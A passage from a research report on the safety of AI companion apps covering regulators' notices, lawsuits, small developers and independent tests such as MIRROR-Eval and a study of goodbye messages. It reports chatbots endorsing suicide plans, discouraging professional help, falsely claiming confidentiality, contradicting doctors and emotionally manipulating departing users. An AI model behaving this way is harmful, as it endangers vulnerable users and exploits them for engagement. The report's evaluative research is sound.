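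Chub AI gave one of the better answers to this question, though it did worst on most of the others. When it detected such images in a prompt, it removed them, reported them to the authorities, warned the user and deleted the account. A company's record on one safeguard therefore doesn't always predict its record on another.

Chub AI also gave the clearest sign of priorities in the Australian answers. The company said it had blocked all explicit characters for Australian users from July 2025, but people who searched for some of them saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN hides a user's location, so the company was telling people how to get round its own block, which a shortage of staff doesn't explain.

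### What compelled answers can establish

Penalties give companies a reason to answer, but eSafety did not test whether the answers were true. Admissions of missing safeguards are more reliable than claims of good practice. A company gains nothing by falsely telling a regulator that it has no moderators, but it has an interest in saying that it red-teams every model.

eSafety's notices also dealt mainly with illegal content, pornography, self-harm and access by children. eSafety did ask whether apps told users how long they had been chatting or suggested other sources of help, and found no robust measures of that kind at Chai, Chub AI or Nomi. The published answers do not show whether companies tested features for their effect on dependence, or rejected a safeguard because it would shorten conversations. Such evidence would be directly relevant to the claim that companies choose engagement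 over safety.

Four companies also can't represent the whole market. Brigham and colleagues found 489 companion apps in the app stores, and popular services probably differ from the rest in staffing and scrutiny. A popular app can afford moderators that a solo developer can't, but it may attract more people who want to misuse it. Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s within a month of the reporting period, so its answers describe a product that soon changed.

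### What changed after the notices

The companies told eSafety about several changes, some complete and others planned:

- **Character.AI** removed open-ended chat from its under-18 version, introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and reported work on a sentiment analysis tool.
- **Chai** ended free access to chat in Australia, improved its system for user reports and began redirecting some harmful messages as users sent them.
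- **Chub AI** blocked its service in Australia.
- **Nomi** expanded its hidden instructions against child exploitation and self-harm, and committed to further age assurance.

eSafety called the improved age checks and Chub AI's withdrawal positive developments. The notices did not necessarily cause them. The regulator's press statement describes Chub AI's withdrawal as following the notice process, but its full report dates the block to 1 October 2025, 15 days before the notices went out. Earlier contact with the regulator may have prompted it, but the notice itself can't have.

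Character.AI's change came 13 days after its notice, but it applied in other countries too, and the company was then facing American lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill. Its age checks for Australians were also part of a system it had announced more widely.

Chai provides better evidence that regulation can trigger a change. The company said it ended free access in Australia on 8 March 2026, one day before most of the country's binding codes on age-restricted material took effect. The new legal duties are therefore a more likely cause than the questions Chai had received five months earlier.

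Even these measures had modest results. Chai's subscription keeps out some children who can't pay, but it doesn't verify anyone's age, and it earns the company money. Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia protected people there who didn't use a VPN, but left the product unchanged for everyone else. Nomi's new instructions and Chai's redirection of harmful messages went further, because they changed what the chatbots would say.

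### The American inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to describe how they measured and limited harm to children from chatbots acting as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Only Character Technologies sold mainly companionship, so the inquiry largely covered general technology companies.

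The FTC's questions addressed companies' priorities more directly than eSafety's did. It asked how the companies made money from engagement, how they developed and approved characters, and how they tested for harm before and after release. Together, the answers could show whether a company knew that a profitable feature was also harmful. But the FTC used a power meant for broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, and it does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

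The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over consumer and safety risks, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. That investigation covers AI products generally and does not replace the missing answers about companions.

### Replika and Meta

Italy's data protection authority issued an order against Replika in February 2023, then investigated its developer, Luka, and fined the company €5 million in 2025. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, connects the fine to poor age checks. The authority found that Replika had no way to check users' ages at the time of the order, although Luka claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the checks Luka added later were still deficient, and that the company had not properly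 identified a legal basis for processing users' data.

These findings concern data protection and don't establish that Replika harmed any particular child. They do bear on whether the company could have foreseen use by minors, since a company that excludes minors has already recognised that they might use its product. A basic age screen is also cheap to build, though a reliable one is not, so lack of money is a weak explanation for having none.

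Meta could afford almost any safeguard. Yet Reuters reported that its legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the leaked guidelines on "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its confirmation matters more than the dispute about the examples, because it shows that written rules and several layers of review had not prevented the problem.

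In July 2025 Business Insider reported on a second leak, of guidelines for contractors who were helping to train Meta's customised chatbots to message users first. The guidelines listed improving user retention as one of the aims. Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages. It said a chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages, and would stop if the user ignored the first follow-up.

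The leak is good evidence that Meta designed a companion-like feature partly to get users to return, but it doesn't show that anyone at Meta warned of harm and was overruled. The limits suggest that someone had thought about unwanted messages, though stopping messages when a user doesn't reply does little for a lonely user who always replies.

### Court documents on Character.AI

Although the families' cases ended in settlements, a state lawsuit has made some company information public. Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, alleging that they marketed the app as safe for young people while it exposed them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. The state also alleges that some chatbots imitated characters from children's programmes such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* and others presented themselves as therapists or doctors, according to Bot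 Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). BriefTea's *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit* reported that Kentucky released the complaint without redactions in October, though its claims remain allegations.

According to Character.AI's own records, cited in the complaint, 2.1 million American accounts created by 13 March 2025 had a declared age under 18. The company could therefore see that it had this many young users at least seven months before it announced the end of open-ended chat for them. The true number was probably higher. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general argued that weak age checks between 2022 and 2025 had probably caused the company to classify many children as adults.

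The attorneys general said in a filing that their investigations had identified possible violations involving safety claims, age checks and chatbots posing as professionals. The filing is not a court finding that the company broke the law. The attorneys general had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before it went bankrupt.

The bankruptcy also revealed some of the company's spending. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites 404 Media for these figures from the chief executive's court declaration. From January to August 2026, it spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, about a third of what it spent on computing. The figures don't include a separate total for safety. Dividing the budget into computing and safety staff would be misleading, because the classifiers that read messages also use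 computing power.

By August, Character.ai was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and had cut its workforce. The figures don't show how many of the 37 safety staff it kept. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself said the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. A company in that position has good reason to cut any work that brings in no revenue, whatever its managers think of safety.

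A change of ownership also makes it uncertain whether Character.AI's restrictions on minors will last. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states objected that these restrictions were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The company's statement on the auction, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, describes the buyer as committed to maintaining its safety standards, but the attorneys general wanted conditions that any buyer would have to meet.

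### Four small developers

Leaks and regulators' notices mostly concern companies large enough to attract attention. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay platforms for *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) and interviewed four people who had built one, often alone.

Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks. When the Bureau spoke to him, it had nearly 400 users and earned roughly $100 a month, probably not enough to pay a moderator for more than a day. His moderation tool had flagged one conversation as possible child sexual abuse material, and he also read users' conversations himself. The site falsely described chats as encrypted and private, and Campo admitted he needed to add encryption as soon as possible.

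Lack of money may explain why Seewa AI had no moderators, but it doesn't explain the false promise of privacy, which Campo could have deleted in a minute. Before adding encryption, he built a system that emailed users who had been away for several days. One sample message read "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" In a one-person company, the order in which the developer builds things is fairly direct evidence of his priorities.

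Dennis Colley, who runs HereHaven from Canada, said he was trying to win users who were leaving Character.AI after it introduced restrictions on minors. He said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take".

Minh Luong ran OpenCharacter alone until he sold it to an undisclosed buyer. He said the platform had 100,000 users, mostly engaged in romantic or sexual roleplay. Users could connect AI models of their choice, including models without safety training, so a filter built into any one model would have protected only some users. He thought the users were fairly young but collected no data on age. The average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. He told the Bureau that developers had every incentive to keep people on their apps for longer.

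Rudolf Fancsiki was the most explicit about the trade-off between safety and audience size. He and his wife run AICHIKI, a roleplay app, from Romania and read flagged content themselves. He had raised the minimum age from 13 to 16 and required users' characters to be at least 16 too, but he said that stronger age verification would drive users away. He came close to admitting that he weighed a safeguard against the size of his audience, though he may have been right about the effect. If only one small app checks ages, its users can easily switch to another.

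Fancsiki also shows that a tiny team can do some human moderation, at least while the app is small. But moderation doesn't scale the way the software does. Luong said he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and a couple reading flagged chats at home could not keep up with that kind of growth for long.

The four developers can't represent the hundreds of other small apps. They agreed to talk to journalists and were unusually frank about habits that a more cautious developer would hide. Other developers may be more careful, or may just be less open about what they do. The interviews are most useful for showing how decisions happen in companies too small for internal memos, where one person can choose the model, write the privacy promise, set the price and read the chats.

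## Independent tests of live apps

Companies' answers to regulators describe safeguards but rarely show how well they work. Outsiders can test some of these safeguards by using an app as an ordinary customer would. Some researchers record what appears on each screen, while others pose as a user in distress and rate the chatbot's replies.

### Thirty apps, screen by screen

In December 2025, Brigham and colleagues tested 30 of the 489 companion apps they had found in the app stores. The sample included the 10 apps with the most reviews, 10 chosen at random from the rest of the top 10%, and 10 chosen at random from the remaining 90%. One researcher signed up to each app as an adult, went through its menus, sent nine scripted messages and tried to delete the account. The sample is valuable because it includes lesser-known apps, while most other evidence concerns a few famous products.

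Twenty-four of the 30 apps had an adult rating in the app stores, and five of those never confirmed the user's age in the app. All nine adult-rated apps in the most-reviewed group confirmed it, compared with 10 of the 15 in the other two groups. The checks usually relied on users to give their age truthfully. Character.AI and Jupi AI also offered optional checks by an outside company, which used a photo or face scan and an identity document.

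Fourteen of the 30 apps showed a disclaimer about AI. It usually appeared at the top of the chat, where new messages soon pushed it off the screen. Only two apps kept it visible throughout. Four apps had parental controls, and all four were among the ten most reviewed.

The script included the messages "im not feeling well today" and "im depressed". Every app responded to both with only the character's reply, adding no notice such as a helpline number. For ethical reasons the researchers did not mention suicide or self-harm, so the result doesn't show that the apps lacked a crisis response. Users would also learn to ignore a helpline notice that appeared after every sad remark.

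The terms of service of seven apps directed people in a mental health crisis to outside help. Five of the seven were in the most-reviewed group, and none was in the least-reviewed group. Someone in crisis is unlikely to consult the terms of service, so this protection is weak.

Each group had only ten apps, so the differences between popular and obscure apps are suggestive at best. Brigham and colleagues warn against treating their counts as representative of the market. Still, the pattern fits what small developers told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism about their moderation and age checks. It also makes it less likely that the famous companies look bad only because reporters have examined them more closely.

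A walkthrough can also test what companies declare about the data their apps collect. Seven apps asked users about their sexual or romantic interests, and seven asked which gender they wanted their companion to be. Apple's store has a category for declaring that an app collects this kind of sensitive information, but only one of the apps that asked these questions had declared it.

### Manipulative design in five popular apps

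Rauh and colleagues looked at fewer apps in more detail. In November 2025 they recorded themselves signing up for Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, using the free features, paying for a subscription and cancelling it. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. For most of the recordings, two researchers marked up each app independently and then compared notes.

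The researchers recorded 276 dark patterns across the five apps. Of these, 87 involved hidden, delayed or misleading information, such as a claim that a character had "infinite" memory. Another 100 involved skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. The remaining 89 fitted neither group. They also recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphic design.

| App | Hidden or misleading information | Skewed choices | Anthropomorphic design |
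|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 |

These counts are a poor way to rank the apps. Researchers have more to mark in an app with more screens, and a small "X" counts as much as a false claim. The annotators also disagreed on 12% of the dark patterns in the mixed group, twice the average rate, often over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

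Of the 171 instances of anthropomorphic design, 67 were in the interface and 84 were in the chatbot's replies. The researchers could not tell where the other 20 were. A company can't fully predict what a language model will write, but it chooses every word and picture in the interface, so it could remove more than a third of these features without retraining a model.

Dark patterns are also relevant to the claim that companies put engagement ahead of safety, because a shortage of staff doesn't explain them. Someone at Linky had to build a daily reward and place it on the subscription screen. Paradot told users that their character was forming memories of them, then showed a sales pitch when they tried to look at those memories. However, Rauh and colleagues didn't test how the same apps handled a crisis, so their study can't show that a company built rewards instead of a safeguard. They also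 didn't measure how the designs affected users, even where the effect seems obvious, as when a Nomi character pleaded with a researcher who said they were leaving.

### How MIRROR-Eval works

Walkthroughs use few messages, but many of the worst failures appear only in a long conversation with someone in trouble. Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to an untested chatbot, so they use simulated users, played by testers or language models from a description of a person.

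In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues introduce MIRROR-Eval, one of the largest such tests. Most of the researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and one is at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

The researchers began by writing six personas, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. They took some details from a Singaporean study of people who had died by suicide. Each persona had an "ideation" version, with thoughts of dying but no plan, and a "planning" version, with an explicit plan. Clinicians consider that a move from ideation to planning calls for a different response.

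A language model, Gemma, then played each persona. It read the conversation so far and wrote the next message, which went to the chatbot through the public interface that customers use. Each conversation ran for 20 turns; in pilot tests, most had stopped developing by about turn 15.

The researchers tested Replika, three characters on Character.AI and four general-purpose chatbots. The Character.AI characters were a best friend, a therapist and a bully, all running on the same default model, so that differences between them would reflect the character more than the model. The researchers ran each combination of the eight chatbots, six personas and two stages ten times, which produced 960 conversations.

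Finally, another language model, GPT-5.4, labelled every reply using a list of nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful ones included glorifying suicide, discouraging professional help and giving information about suicide methods. The protective ones included referring the user to a crisis service and encouraging contact with friends or family. One reply could receive several labels, so a conversation with five harmful labels could contain fewer than five harmful replies.

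### What the 960 conversations contained

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful labels | Average harmful labels per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

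Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful labels per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that the researchers tested in its ordinary mode, also did badly. Without it, the general-purpose average would fall to about 2.7. A product's category is therefore a useful warning sign, but each product still needs to be tested.

Even the best chatbots, GPT-5.5 and Claude, each received at least one harmful label in nearly half of their conversations. Liao and colleagues regard these as isolated errors. Most of GPT-5.5's harmful labels at the ideation stage were for presenting the chatbot as better than, or a replacement for, the people in the user's life. One would expect this failure in a companion app, but OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 for general use.

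Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots differed most in how often they referred users to crisis services or other professional help. At the ideation stage, 5.4% of companion-app conversations included a referral, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots. At the planning stage, the figures rose to 17.9% and 96.7%. Simulated users told companion apps about a suicide plan in 240 conversations, and about 197 of those included no referral.

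This is hard to reconcile with Character.AI's statement to eSafety that it directed users to support. The company's list of trigger terms may have missed what the simulated users wrote. Or the app may have shown a helpline pop-up outside the conversation, which might not have counted as a referral because the judge rated the chatbot's replies. In one transcript, a Character.AI filter interrupted the chat only after 18 turns in which the simulated user had described a plan. The conversation then resumed, and the next reply was also harmful.

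The best friend was in some ways the most dangerous character. At the planning stage it received an average of 21.2 harmful labels, compared with 19.7 for the bully. The bully's worst behavior was shaming the user, mostly at the ideation stage. The best friend more often affirmed the user's hopeless beliefs, presented suicide as peaceful and endorsed the plan.

The companion apps did worst in this test with the 68-year-old widow, although much of the public argument about them concerns children. At the planning stage they averaged 29.2 harmful labels in conversations with her and 16.0 with the 13-year-old girl. The test used only six personas, so the difference may come from how the researchers wrote these two. Still, even a perfect age check would not have protected the widow. Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for under-18s months before the test, so its results for the teenage personas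 show what a child who got past the age check might encounter.

### How far to trust the numbers

Six experts reviewed the definitions that the judge applied, and their average agreement was at least 90% for each part of the list. They did not check the judge's labels against the transcripts, so their review does not show how often GPT-5.4 applied the definitions correctly. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that using one judge may introduce bias, and that part of the rise in harmful labels at the planning stage may reflect the judge's sensitivity to more explicit language.

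Only four of the six experts agreed with the definition of "early signs" of risk in a user's messages, and only four agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care". The researchers revised the list after hearing from them. The disagreement over professional care matters more because that was the most common harmful label for companion apps at the planning stage. But the main finding doesn't depend on that label, since removing it would still leave companion apps with about 13 harmful labels per planning conversation and general-purpose chatbots with about 4.

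A bigger weakness is that the study covered only two companion apps. Of the 480 companion-app conversations, 360 took place on Character.AI and the rest on Replika. Repeating each conversation ten times makes the estimates for those two apps more precise, but the results can't be generalized to Chai, Nomi or the hundreds of smaller apps. The personas also wrote in a Singaporean style, including colloquial Singaporean English, and a model trained mostly on American text might handle them worse than an American user.

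### Why recognising a crisis was not enough

The judge also rated whether each chatbot had recognised the danger. Grok fully recognised it in 85% of conversations and received five or more harmful labels in almost the same share. Among general-purpose chatbots, better recognition was weakly linked to safer replies, with a correlation of −0.165, where −1 would mean that better recognition always went with less harm.

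A chatbot that recognises a user is in danger still has to stop what it was doing and respond well, and the transcripts show several ways of failing to do so. When a simulated middle-aged man told the therapist character on Character.AI about his suicidal thoughts, it acknowledged the risk at one point but also mocked his drinking and told him his wife was disappointed in him. Grok recognised the widow's wish to die, called it "honest, not bad", and offered to talk at three in the morning instead of suggesting a doctor. In another conversation, Grok gave the 13-year-old two crisis lines and, in the same reply, affirmed her wish to disappear.

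A kind tone can also make a harmful reply harder to detect. When the widow told Replika that she was about to act on her plan, it replied gently, as though she were going to bed. A filter looking for hostile or explicit language would probably pass that reply. At the ideation stage, companion apps listened without judgement about 60% as often as general-purpose chatbots did, and they lagged further behind in referring users to help.

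One reason may be that a chatbot built for role-play normally accepts the user's premise and continues the scene, which is dangerous when the premise is real. The best friend character narrated the user's plan as though it were a scene in a story and described its own character's feelings. Chai's objection to mood tracking, that fiction is often sad, also concerns the difficulty of telling role-play from reality. This explanation is an inference from a few transcripts, and Liao and colleagues say their data can't determine whether the failures came from the system prompt, the training, the product's design or something else.

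Their figures on recognition also need careful reading. On Character.AI, full recognition fell from between 62% and 88% of conversations at the ideation stage to between 17% and 28% at the more dangerous planning stage. The scoring rules probably exaggerate that fall. A conversation could not count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed a single message about a plan, and such messages are far more common at the planning stage. Claude's score also fell, from 100% to 77%, though it still had the fewest conversations above the five-label threshold.

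These results show that a company can't prove its app is safe just by reporting that its classifier is accurate. A classifier with perfect recall would detect that Daniel is in danger, but the app could still let Mara answer him in character.

### Other conversations with the same apps

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika and Character.AI on a wider range of problems. Their nine personas had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic "incel" community. A clinical psychologist helped choose their descriptions. On Replika, each persona first spent 40 exchanges getting to know a chatbot in boyfriend or girlfriend mode, because an app may treat a new account differently from an established one. A language model then played the persona through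 scenarios such as secret dieting, heavy drinking and withdrawal from friends. Before messages reached Replika, a second check sent back any that seemed out of character.

A GPT-5 classifier rated 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586 replies as harmful. On Replika, 91% of replies supported or mirrored what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused something or set a boundary. When a persona said it intended to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. One persona planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika praised her for taking responsibility and promised to support the plan "no matter what".

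Juneja and Lomidze also found no harmful replies from Replika in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, which seems to contradict MIRROR-Eval. Several differences may explain this. They asked whether each reply was harmful overall, while MIRROR-Eval's judge could attach several harmful labels to one reply. Replika also did much worse in MIRROR-Eval once the user had a suicide plan, not only suicidal thoughts. Replika may also have changed between the tests. The result is based on few replies, since the percentages for most scenarios would fit about 32 replies each.

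If both results are right, Replika may respond better to an open statement about suicide than to the problems that often accompany one. In the same study, 47% of its replies were harmful when a depressed persona withdrew from other people. Replika told one withdrawn persona that it didn't need anyone else. When a persona with an eating disorder tried to make up for having eaten, 62.5% of replies were harmful. A safeguard that responds only to suicidal language would miss both problems.

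Juneja and Lomidze checked their classifier more thoroughly than Liao and colleagues did, by labelling 250 exchanges themselves. The classifier agreed with them 86.8% of the time, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, a classifier that called every reply harmless would have agreed about 85% of the time. This agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier finds harmful replies, and the study's exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between scenarios.

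Human testers also found that safeguards can weaken during a long conversation, which short tests would miss. In *No license required*, a report for two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) held one long conversation with each of five popular therapist or psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. The characters at first discouraged the user from abruptly stopping antidepressants. Later, two supported coming off the drugs under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personal schedules for doing so, and one told the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice. All five also claimed that the conversation was confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data.

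Five conversations are too few to show how common such failures are, but the report shows that a safeguard that works on the fifth message can fail on the fiftieth. A company that red-teams its models with single questions would miss this kind of failure.

An older study suggests that weak crisis handling is not new. Between August and October 2024, Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, role-played two troubled young people with Replika, Snapchat's My AI, and therapist or psychologist characters on Character.AI, Chai and PolyBuzz. Their ratings were good 89% of the time for avoiding harmful statements and misinformation, but only 39% of the time for monitoring and responding to risk. The products have changed too much since then for these figures to describe them today. The gap between the two scores is still useful, because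 a chatbot can avoid harmful statements and still fail someone who needs help.

Most research on chatbots and suicide is narrower than any of these studies. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), found that most tests used a single message written by a researcher. None of the studies followed young people to see what happened after they talked to a chatbot. The reviewers, who work at the American helpline Crisis Text Line, also question whether a referral is enough. In one set of interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, nobody had called a crisis line after a chatbot suggested it, and some had found the suggestion distressing. The gap in referrals between companion apps and other chatbots is therefore strong evidence of a missing safeguard, but weaker evidence of how many people it would help.

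The review also gives a reason to doubt language models as judges. In earlier research, chatbots rating possible replies to suicidal people consistently scored warm-sounding replies higher than experts did, even when the experts thought the replies inappropriate. A judge with that tendency would score companion apps too favourably. Liao and colleagues gave their judge a detailed list of harmful behaviours, which may have reduced the problem, but nobody can tell whether it did without human labels.

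### Testing an app and testing its model

Companion companies that rent a model usually reach it through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send messages to another company's model. Liao and colleagues assume that a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe app, because the product's design also shapes what users encounter. They base this partly on an earlier benchmark of AI character platforms by Wei, Zhang and Tyson.

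Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, measured the difference for five general-purpose chatbots. They used 30 questions related to suicide, which clinicians had already sorted into five levels of risk. In March 2026 they sent each question 100 times to each company's public website and 100 times to the corresponding model through an API with no system prompt, collecting 30,000 answers in total. A classifier recorded whether each answer gave the information requested, and it agreed with human raters on 96% of a sample of 300.

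The chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions 4.6% of the time on their public websites and 24.8% of the time through the API. For questions at the next level of risk, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. Claude answered one of the most dangerous questions every time through the API and never on its website. Much of a well-known chatbot's protection therefore seems to come from safeguards the company adds around the model, and a companion app company that uses the model through the API doesn't automatically get them.

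The extra layers didn't always help. Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often on its website than through the API, and ChatGPT did so for a few of the most dangerous questions. More caution could also do harm. One message was from someone with suicidal thoughts asking for advice, and Grok always answered it directly through the API but never on its website. Direct answers to this message usually pointed the person towards help, so a low rate of direct answers doesn't always mean an app is safer.

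Cantor and colleagues tested through the API without a system prompt, rather than in a companion app. They describe this as a conservative scenario, since most apps add their own instructions. Those instructions could make a model safer, but they could also tell it to stay in character and agree with the user, in which case the app might do worse than the bare model. MIRROR-Eval can't separate these possibilities because it tested only finished products. To find out which layer failed, researchers would need to run the same simulated users against the bare model, the model with its persona, and the complete app. Companion companies could do this at any time, but outsiders usually don't know which model an app uses or what its system prompt contains.

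A companion company that says it chose a safe model, as Chub AI told eSafety, may be telling the truth and still be offering an unsafe app. The public can check whether the app is safe only by testing it.

### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after launch

In April 2025, Common Sense Media's tests suggested that general-purpose chatbots tended to have stricter protections than companion apps, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025). MIRROR-Eval mostly supports that view, but Common Sense Media's more recent work complicates it.

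On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, promising stronger protections, alerts to parents about dangerous chats and less "friend"-like behaviour. The mode starts automatically for users known or suspected to be teenagers, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. The group tested ChatGPT for five weeks before the announcement and again from 25 August, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

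Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but the parental alerts were less reliable. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. The testers also found that some protections had worsened with the new mode.

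Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the product failed on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense treats as red lines. The teen mode had largely stopped ending replies with follow-up questions, but it still used other language that invited teenagers to keep talking, even during a crisis. GPT-5.5's most common fault in MIRROR-Eval was similar, which makes that fault less likely to be a quirk of one judge. A general-purpose chatbot can respond well to a direct statement about suicide and still encourage a distressed teenager to keep talking to it.

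The rating doesn't show that ChatGPT became less safe overall. In October 2025 Common Sense Media gave it the milder-sounding rating of "high risk", but a month later gave its use for mental health support the lowest rating. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the new assessment combines those two testing plans, so one grade now covers what used to be two. The group also judges products against the standard it thinks children deserve. Its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated general-purpose chatbots unacceptable for that purpose, while noting that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide. MIRROR-Eval compares products with one another, so ChatGPT could do better than Replika on that test and still fail Common Sense Media's assessment.

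Common Sense Media began testing ChatGPT for Teens a week after OpenAI announced it, so its results describe the protections that the first users got. This timing makes the assessment unusually relevant to the charge that safeguards come late. Someone relying on press releases would conclude that the product had parental alerts from the start. For older apps, a test in 2026 can't show what safeguards Replika had in 2017 or Character.AI had in 2022. If an app has no working crisis response today, the company may never have built one, may have built one that doesn't work, or may have weakened it when it changed models.

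OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny. The objection could be partly valid if the alerts depend on an account's history, because the testers' accounts were new. But a worried parent who has just linked an account is also starting with a new link, and would expect the alerts to work immediately.

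## Experiments and user studies on attachment and engagement features

A good content filter may be enough, even if it is added after launch, if the affection and apparent neediness that make companion apps appealing are harmless. But if those features make people dependent or unhappy, the company has to change the product itself. Surveys can't show whether the features cause harm, because people who talk to a chatbot every night differ in many ways from people who don't, and finding that they are lonelier doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

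### Saying goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply when a user says they are leaving. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two people classified the replies.

On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the character would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a company can build a companion that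 lets people leave. Chai had a lower rate than Character.AI, although Character.AI had far more safety staff.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each person talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages copied from the apps, chosen at random. Participants could press a prominent "End Conversation" button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

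| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, sounds more dramatic than it is because people who got a neutral farewell hardly wrote anything more. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people for about 80 extra seconds. Still, a single sentence produced a difference in messages of 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

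Curiosity best explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers measured these feelings by questionnaire instead of inducing them, so these explanations are less certain than the finding that people sent extra messages. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three-quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot.

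In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. A user doesn't need to be attached to a character for the tactic to work, so it could affect people on their first day.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the threat of restraint and 70 after the claim to need the user. It was 43 after the hint, not significantly different from neutral. The risk of losing customers may therefore discourage companies from using the crudest manipulation, but it seems unlikely to stop them from using the hint, which works best.

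These experiments lasted minutes and involved adults who were new to the chatbot. They show that manipulative replies delay people's departure, but the researchers did not measure effects on sleep, mood or relationships. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers asked for such replies or training produced them. The audit is therefore stronger evidence of what the apps do than of what the companies intended. But any company could repeat the test on its own app before launch.

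### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

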